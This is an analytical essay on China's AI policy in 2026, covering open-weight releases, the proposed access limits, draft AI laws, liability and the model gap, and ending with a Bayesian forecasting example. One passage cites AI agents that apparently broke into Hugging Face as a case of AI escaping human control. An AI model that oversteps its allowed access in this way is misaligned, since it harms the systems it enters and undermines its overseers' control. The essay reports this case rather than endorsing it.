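Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%, because the filter removed only about a sixth of the gain.

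Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the day after the discussion in Wuzhen, and anyone who has the missing material can now try to teach it to the model. Still, Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability for the sake of safety, which is better evidence of concern than a signed pledge. The sacrifice does not seem to have hurt its position much. On 3 December the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

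Alibaba, by contrast, did not release the weights of its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, when it launched in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Yet its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in Wuzhen that only open source could bring AI into wide use, according to Xinhua. His remark is compatible with the decision if Alibaba gives away its smaller models to attract users and charges for its best one.

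Alibaba was already keeping some models closed in July, and laboratory leaders told Graylin this was a business decision, though the company's attendance at official talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models might suggest government pressure. DeepSeek has less need to charge for its models. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep publishing its weights.

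### Whether Beijing will limit access

The commerce ministry led those talks in June and early July 2026, with ByteDance and Z.ai also present. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones and some not yet released. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The access limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

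On 17 July, just over a week after Reuters published this, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source at the Shanghai conference. Laboratory leaders there told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. He offers three explanations: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The first explanation can't apply to the companies that were present when the restriction was discussed.

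Xi's commitment to openness doesn't rule out restrictions either. Kristy Loke, writing for the Asia Society, thinks that Xi's idea of openness also includes sharing knowledge and infrastructure, and that whether China keeps publishing weights is "almost beside the point". Xi could therefore keep his commitment even if the best models stayed private.

Legal experts at a roundtable in May 2026 suggested regulating open-source AI in three tiers, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China. Restricting an open-weight model to China would in practice mean not publishing it, because a Chinese user could send a copy abroad in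 minutes.

Each likely decision would favour different people:

| Decision on the best models | Who gains | Who loses | Priority it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may publish them after simple paperwork | Foreign users, and start-ups that build on free models | Companies that sell closed models; victims of misuse | Economic growth and influence abroad |
| Companies may publish them only after outside tests for dangerous abilities | The public; laboratories that do the testing | Small developers, who would find delays hardest to afford | Safety |
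| The best models stay in China | Security agencies | Foreign customers, and Chinese laboratories that rely on them | National security |
| Companies may publish them after stricter checks on political content | The CAC | Developers, and users who want uncensored answers | Social governance |

So far, companies' behaviour fits the first row best, though Alibaba decided on its own to sell its flagship model. A rule that stopped Moonshot from publishing its next model because of its score on a hacking test would be strong evidence for the second row.

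### How a single AI law gave way to separate rules

The 2017 AI plan called for the first AI laws by 2025. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to send to the national legislature, but its 2025 plan did not. In November 2026, Caixin noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

Instead, the government regulated one problem at a time, with separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended this approach in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. He said small, quick rules had solved real problems. He also said AI's uses differ so much between industries that a single law might contain only vague principles. He wants lawmakers to wait until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

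The first of these conditions may never be met while AI keeps changing so quickly. Several experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily in October called this the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, changing course is very hard.

Separate rules also carry less weight in court. The lawyer Zeng Lin told the same newspaper that the 2023 regulation on generative AI ranks only as a ministry rule. A judge can use it to decide how careful a company should have been, but cannot rely on it directly to find that the company infringed a copyright. Zhi himself wants a higher-ranking law to cover algorithm registration and safety assessments.

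Judges needed guidance on AI disputes before China had a national AI law, so on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles based on existing laws such as the civil code. The court left out questions on which it could not find agreement, including whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted work. According to Yicai, some of those consulted compared training to human learning and thought it impractical to ask millions of owners for permission. Others replied that a model may reproduce a writer's work or compete with it, and that current copyright law has no exception for training.

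Cities are also experimenting with AI laws, which Liaowang, a magazine published by Xinhua, describes as trials for future national rules. In August, Hangzhou published a draft regulation that a local newspaper called the first in China with a separate chapter on open source. Under the draft, the city would support open-source communities, grade the safety risks of open models and waive liability for some people who share data. Hangzhou is home to both DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it has more to gain from generous rules than most places do.

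The idea of a single AI law returned in 2026. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature was more cautious the same day. It listed the subject for research and drafting, with a review only if circumstances allowed. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a "foundational and comprehensive" law, along with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This added little to the May promise, though many people took it as news, and Wang gave no date for a draft.

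### What scholars want in the law

Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a "model law" in 2023 and later revised it. It would require a licence for risky AI products and services on a "negative list", and only registration for the rest. In 2024 a group led by Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, proposed special duties for "critical AI", which would include very large general models as well as systems that seriously affect people's rights.

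The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Its drafters visited more than 20 companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99 before releasing it on 24 September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, told Red Star News that the risks of AI come from a mismatch between a system and its task, and not from how powerful the machine is. The draft therefore grades three things:

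- **What the system can do**, in four levels, from assisting a person to acting on its own.
- **How reliable its judgement is**, also in four levels. This covers accuracy, noticing errors, staying within set limits and letting people take over.
- **How much the task matters**, in three levels, depending on who could suffer harm, how badly, and whether anyone could undo it.

Suppose an AI agent works without supervision but often misses its own mistakes. A hospital could not let it change patients' medicine doses but might let it book their appointments. Sun would rather give a weak system easier work than scrap it. Some uses would be illegal no matter how well the system performed, and companies would have to repeat the assessment when a model or its task changed.

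This approach works better for hospital software than for an AI that might escape human control. A regulator who looked only at the task assigned to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have learned little about the danger they posed. Under the draft, a regulator could still catch such a system by giving it a low grade on how well it stays within limits, but only if the tests are good. Sun admits that the method for testing a system's judgement is one of the points that most need work.

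The scheme is awkward to apply to open models, because assessors would examine a particular version in a particular use and setting. A developer who publishes weights can't know every use in advance, so whoever deploys the model would presumably have to do much of the work.

### Who pays for harm

The drafts and the court's guidance both have to address *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm. For now, the court holds a company liable only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter standard. This is fairly favourable to developers. For example, when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the company becomes liable if that person complains and the company doesn't act in time, as People's Court Daily explains.

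The court borrowed that procedure from the rules for internet platforms. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, told Procuratorate Daily that the comparison is weak because a platform passes on what other people write, whereas an AI developer shapes the answers by choosing the data, design and filters. Li Shiliang, a member of the national legislature, also wants developers to bear more responsibility.

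Some of the court's senior members shared this concern. According to the same court newspaper, when they reviewed the guidance they wanted it to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. In copyright cases, the guidance does require a developer who denies copying an illustrator's work to show the court where its training data came from and how it trained its model, which the illustrator could hardly discover alone.

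Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University approves of the fault rule because it spares companies the constant fear of punishment. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, he said that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back innovation. He repeated the view that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, so his position has changed little since 2017, when he told people to embrace AI.

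The court was most lenient toward open-source developers. If they give away code modules for building AI and publicly explain the modules' functions and risks, a judge may excuse them when someone else uses the code to cause harm. The court reasoned that these developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users. The model law from the Academy of Social Sciences had already proposed much the same exemption, so this may be another case of a scholar's idea becoming a rule.

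The exemption may not cover a whole model, since the court wrote of "some code modules", and today's developers may not qualify for it. The lawyer You Yunting read the licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found disclaimers but no account of the risks. He expects companies to rewrite their licences soon. They might also meet the condition by describing the risks in a model's technical documents. The exemption gives companies a reason to look for dangers and publish what they find, but if the developer is exempt, the injured person may have nobody to sue except an anonymous user.

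### What to look for in an official draft

Companies could gain from a single law if it replaced overlapping rules. Businesses have complained about duplicate requirements, too many approvals before launch and heavy costs for small firms. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft responds to all three complaints while protecting users' rights. Ministries might lose some authority, because each can now write rules for its own field and a national law could give one agency the lead. People harmed by AI would gain most if the law shifted the burden of proof from victims to companies, which would have to show that they had been careful.

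An official draft of the national AI law would show what the leadership cares about most. Requiring a licence for the most capable models, whatever their use, would put safety first. Broad exemptions and few approval requirements would put growth first, and the phrase "healthy development" in the official plans suggests some preference for this approach. A power to keep advanced models inside China would favour national security.

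The clause on the police would reveal the most about views on social governance. The Zhejiang draft presumes that AI used in courts, law enforcement and public safety is high-impact, so these systems would face the closest checks. If legislators kept the scholars' clause and let people challenge a police system's decisions in court, they would be putting legal rights ahead of the state's freedom to keep order. If they exempted the police, the law would regulate a company's shopping assistant more strictly than a state watch list.

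## What the evidence since 2017 says about China's future course

To forecast what Beijing will do about open models or an AI law, it helps to start with expectations from 2017 and 2018, because enough time has passed to check most of them.

### Checking the expectations of 2017 and 2018

Ding mostly told readers what to watch, so the verdicts below show whether the developments he thought possible happened. The last three rows are targets from the 2017 AI plan.

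| Expectation | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts engage more with AI safety | Scientists, regulators and Xi have all warned of losing control | Borne out |
| Civil-military integration transforms the armed forces | More civilian suppliers, but little public evidence of how well their products work | Unclear |
| Over-investment leads to boom and bust | Clear booms and one sharp fall in funding, but no general collapse | Boom borne out, bust unclear |
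| Worries about privacy grow | Lawsuits, objections from residents and a privacy law | Borne out |
| Private companies help to score every citizen | No national score; commercial scores stayed separate | Not borne out |
| Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan by 2025 | More than 1.2 trillion yuan | Borne out, on a loose definition |
| First AI laws by 2025 | Many regulations, but no national AI law | Not borne out |
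| World's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Close behind the United States in models | Unclear |

The change on safety is large because Chinese participation started so low. Ding counted one person from a Chinese institution among more than 150 at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California. He also found that three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons were at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. By July 2025, at least 22 Chinese companies had signed safety pledges, though signing one takes little effort.

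Civilian firms and the armed forces have clearly moved closer on military AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of its joint report on Chinese models to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the PLA Cyberspace Force. But a list of suppliers can't show whether such ties would revolutionize warfare, which was Ding's question.

Investment in Chinese AI companies has risen and fallen sharply. They received 11.3% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017. Singer and Sheehan report that in the first quarter of 2025, just as DeepSeek became famous, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower than a year earlier. Investment then boomed again. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, notes that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion by 17 July. Its revenue was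 $105 million in 2025, having doubled every year since 2022. If revenue kept doubling, it would still take until 2031 to reach a tenth of the July valuation.

Ding also cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could raise China's GDP by 26%. Spread evenly from 2018 to 2030, this would add about 1.8 percentage points to growth each year. No boost that large has appeared. The core AI industry's expansion in 2025 equaled roughly 0.25% of GDP, and economists still disagree about whether AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

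Ding thought stronger privacy protection might prevent social credit schemes. China never introduced a national score, but its privacy law was probably not the main reason, since the State Council began to restrict social credit penalties the year before the law took effect.

He also hoped that AI might be the first technology in which China set the international standards. A Huawei director had just become chair of a new international committee on AI standards, and Beijing was about to host its first meeting. China has since founded its own AI organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had not been very successful, and that she would wait to see whether a broader range of countries joined this one.

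The 2017 plan was a better guide to investment than to legislation. Mayors, companies and investors could each add to the AI industry's output independently, and officials had some freedom over what to count as part of it. But a national law requires ministries to agree on who will be in charge.

### The AI Potential Index

Ding also used his AI Potential Index to estimate how much of the world's AI capabilities each country already had, on a scale from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. Each score was the average of a country's scores for four drivers of AI development, which Ding measured with *proxies*, things he could count that stand in for something hard to measure.

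| Driver | Proxies | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of chip production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
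| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Every figure is a percentage of the world total. For China, (5.8 + 20.0 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 4 comes to about 17.

The equal weights were only a first assumption. Qi Lu of Baidu thought that data mattered most, and Ding used the index to see how much more it would have to matter for China to match the United States. If data has a weight of *w* and each other driver has a weight of 1, the two countries tie when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which makes *w* about 5.2. Ding said "over four times". So anyone who thought China's data already made it America's equal had to believe that data was about five times as important as chips or any other driver.

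Ding acknowledged that the index's proxies are weak. He used phone users as a proxy for data because he had no comparable figures for data itself. But language models learn mainly from text, and Fu reports that Gao Wen, a former dean at Peking University, has said Chinese data makes up only 1.3% of the world's datasets for large models. Replacing China's 20% share of phone users with that figure lowers its index from 17 to about 12. Using China's share of start-up funding from 2016 instead of 2017 would lower the index from 17 to about 14.

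Ding was right that hardware and money were China's weak points, and they still are. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's latest AI Index, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and counts 50 leading American models and 30 Chinese ones. Yet the two countries' best models are much closer in quality than Ding's index scores of 33 for the United States and 17 for China might suggest. His index measured what goes into AI, and developers can get more from the same inputs by building on published research, working efficiently or training on a stronger model's answers.

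### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute, has tracked it since 2023 by combining many tests into one scale. CAISI (2026) compared the leading American models with DeepSeek V4 Pro. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

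| Estimate | Period | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, reported by China Daily | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily | After a DeepSeek release in September 2026 | About 3%, down from 15% early in the year |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

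The gap measured in percentages is compatible with the gap measured in months. If an American model scores 96 on an easy test and a Chinese model scores 93, the gap is about 3%, but the same two models might score 60 and 30 on a harder test. A small percentage gap may show only that both models answer nearly every question correctly.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the Chinese model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days for the same model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so China looks closer just after a Chinese release than just before the next one.

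The same model's position on a different index changed even more. In late October it was fourth, 3 points behind the best American model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by 4 December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 between those dates. Changes to the index's tests may account for some of the difference.

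Tests that developers can see in advance tend to overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts them 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap also depends on the skill. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models.

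Chinese experts disagree as well. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the gap has never exceeded 14 months since 2023. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers the basic abilities of Chinese models broadly comparable with those of the best foreign ones, but sees weaknesses in difficult reasoning and in using tools. He adds that Chinese chips often run different software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

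The best Chinese models probably trailed the best public American ones by three to eight months in 2026. They presumably trailed American companies' unreleased models by more.

None of this shows what would happen if conditions changed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes abilities that Chinese developers built with their own chips, talent and data from those they got from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. If most of the progress is home-grown, China would keep advancing during an American slowdown and soon catch up, but if most of it comes from American models, Chinese progress would slow as well. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. The committee also wants Washington to build American alternatives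 to Chinese models, which gives it a reason to emphasize that dependence.

Forecasts of the gap differ for similar reasons. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasizes that the United States has three leading companies while China has dozens of capable ones that take turns near the top. Having many laboratories helps if the next advance depends on a good idea that any of them might find, but much less if it requires more chips than any of them can get.

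### Control when strong, growth when weak

How Chinese leaders judge their country's technology may influence policy as much as the actual technological gap does. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which leaders tighten controls when they feel confident about that technology and relax controls when they feel it is weak. The state of the economy matters too, because a weak economy can't absorb a crackdown the way a booming one can.

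| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Large fines; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules; AI law delayed |
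| Since early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

China's leaders now have reason to tighten control over AI because models are strong, but weak growth is a reason for leniency. Singer and Sheehan describe this as the first time since 2017 that the two factors have conflicted. They therefore predict only that leaders will feel freer to tighten control if the economy improves.

The figures suggest that China's AI policy may depend more on how advanced leaders think Chinese AI is than on economic growth. Policy was permissive from 2017 to 2020, when growth was healthy but leaders thought Chinese AI was behind. If the same pattern holds, strong models should bring tighter control now, even in a weak economy. But this is only one period, and regulators had less to regulate then because few people had ever used generative AI.

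Chinese authorities appear to have tightened control since DeepSeek's success. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet its leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These measures protect secrets but do little to limit what the company may build. For ordinary chatbots, filing with the CAC had already become more routine. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

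Singer and Sheehan offer another possible reason for the relaxed treatment of chatbots, unrelated to growth. Censors may have decided that chatbots are less dangerous than they feared, because only one user sees a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan, whereas a post on social media can reach millions.

Fear of job losses further complicates the account. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a sharp rise over two years in worries about AI replacing workers, and says the Party is increasingly worried about this public anxiety. In the original account, a weak economy is a reason to leave AI companies alone, but it becomes a reason to restrain them if officials think AI destroys jobs, as the State Council did in its October guidelines on jobs. Singer thinks China might be the first country to face the social effects of such rapid adoption, which would leave it little foreign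 experience to learn from.

An account with two opposing forces can explain almost any outcome afterwards. To be useful, it needs results that would count against it:

- Growth recovers for two years and Chinese models stay near the frontier, but Beijing does not tighten its rules.
- Chinese models fall a year or more behind, and Beijing tightens anyway.
- Beijing imposes strict tests after a serious accident while growth is still weak. This would show that the account leaves out danger as a cause of policy.

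One small piece of evidence already fits that last possibility. Chinese regulators published their first scenario of AI escaping human control in September 2024, when by this account they should have been thinking about catching up. But the document was voluntary, so it did not slow companies down.

### When expert debate predicted policy

Experts warned about losing control of AI years before the government did. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported in August 2024 that AI safety had already become a higher priority for Beijing, though officials still tied it to competition with other countries. Regulators published their loss-of-control scenario the next month, and less than two years later Xi was speaking publicly about the risk.

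The debate over a national AI law would have misled the same observer, because scholars were publishing complete drafts shortly before the State Council dropped the law from its plans.

The difference probably arose largely because officials could warn about runaway AI in a voluntary framework without taking power from any ministry or money from any company. An AI law would have taken both, at a time when ChatGPT had made leaders afraid of falling behind. Supporters of a law also did not always want strict control. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the drafts, had earlier published an analysis of the softened 2023 rules titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

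Expert debate may therefore be a better guide to what Chinese officials will talk about than to what they will require. The rule protecting food couriers is an exception, but in that case the public was angry and two unpopular platforms bore most of the cost.

These cases are also the ones people remember. A fairer test would list every major proposal Chinese AI experts made in one year, such as 2021, and count how many had entered official language five years later and how many had become binding.

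### Tighter rules or continued acceleration

After Xi's speech in July 2026, Schaefer predicted more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Fu had suggested in November 2025 that competition with Washington might lead Xi to put advancing AI ahead of caution at home.

Fu's forecast has done better so far. Four months after he made it, the Five-Year Plan gave AI Plus a central place, and Chinese companies were still publishing powerful models in November 2026. Schaefer's forecast is less than five months old, a short time for a Chinese regulation that several ministries have to sign. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina in July that China still made only modest demands on the underlying models and concentrated on how people use them.

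Both forecasts could turn out to be right. The CAC might require a dozen laboratories to test their best models while every province keeps installing AI in factories and hospitals. The rise in chatbot filings shows that an industry can grow quickly under a compulsory procedure. The forecasts conflict only if a test makes a company delay or cancel an important release.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggested watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical research on safety or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research without tighter rules would fit Fu's forecast quite well, since it would not slow anyone down. The most likely outcome over the next two years seems to be new tests that most companies can pass within weeks, and continued rapid adoption of AI.

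### How much a new signal should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. The example here is a forecast that by the end of 2028 China will legally require developers to test their most capable models before release for dangerous abilities such as self-replication. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a forecaster begins with a 25% probability that the rule will come, called the *prior*. In odds, that is 1 to 3, or one chance that the rule comes for every three that it doesn't. The forecaster then multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rule were coming divided by the probability of seeing it if the rule were not.

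1. **A leader gives a speech about losing control of AI.** The forecaster thinks such a speech had a 60% chance of happening if the rule is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 3, which is a probability of 2/5, or 40%.
2. **Legislators publish a draft law containing the tests.** The forecaster puts the chance of this at 60% if the rule is coming and 15% if it isn't, so the ratio is 4. The odds become 8 to 3, a probability of 8/11, or about 73%.

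The draft is stronger evidence than leaders' warnings. Leaders often mention dangers without doing much about them, but legislators rarely put this much work into a rule they don't intend to pass.

If the deadline passes without a draft, that is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 85%, or about 0.47, so the probability falls from 40% to about 24%, slightly below the initial estimate.

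The most common mistake would be to count the same signal several times. Suppose that in the month after the speech, a Party journal publishes an essay on the danger and a standards committee issues a new framework. A forecaster who counts them as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the odds from 2:3 to 8:3. That is a probability of 73%, the same as if legislators had published a draft law.

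But the speech may have prompted both the essay and the framework, since editors and committees respond to a leader's speech whether or not a binding rule is coming. If the essay had a 95% chance of appearing after the speech when the rule is coming and a 90% chance when it isn't, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, which raises the forecast from 40% to just over 41%.

For example, TC260 tied its third safety framework to Xi's speech, so the framework's existence is little further evidence of China's future course for someone who has already taken the speech into account. New details in the framework, such as a test that companies must pass, would still count as evidence.

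A draft law might have the same problem. If the speech obliged legislators to produce some kind of draft, the draft's ratio might be 2 instead of 4, and the final probability would be 57%. Signals with separate causes deserve more weight. For instance, a court ruling against a careless developer would add new evidence if the judges had begun the case before the speech.

### Indicators with dates

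A forecast is easier to check if people agree on the evidence before it arrives. Several regular events and official deadlines make this possible:

| When | What to check | Sign of tighter control | Sign of continued acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The premier's annual work report | It promises compulsory tests or limits on advanced models | It mentions mainly adoption and growth |
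| About May 2027 | The year's legislative plans | They schedule a draft AI law for review | They list the law only for research |
| July 2027 | Rules issued in the year since Xi's speech | At least one requires tests for dangerous abilities | All the new measures on such abilities are voluntary |
| December 2027 | The best Chinese models | The government has stopped a company from publishing one | Companies still publish them freely |
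| End of 2027 | The AI Plus target of 70% | Officials postpone it to protect jobs | Officials declare it met and aim higher |
| End of 2030 | The AI Plus target of 90% and the 2017 plan's final goals | Officials put conditions on further adoption | Officials announce success and set new targets |

Sales of new phones could account for much of the progress towards the AI Plus targets, so the share of larger manufacturers that use AI would be a more informative check on adoption. That share was just over 30% in late 2026. If it is still below 40% at the end of 2027, adoption will be well behind the plan, even if the targets are met.

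Two more numbers would help to test Singer and Sheehan's account. One is the lag of the best Chinese open model on Raschka's measure in December 2027. It would have to be about 270 days for Ahmed's warning to come true. The other is youth unemployment in August 2027, compared with 18.9% in August of both 2025 and 2026. On their account, Beijing should tighten control if the lag is still around three months and unemployment has fallen. It should loosen the rules if the lag has grown to nine months and unemployment has risen, unless it has come to blame AI for the lost jobs.
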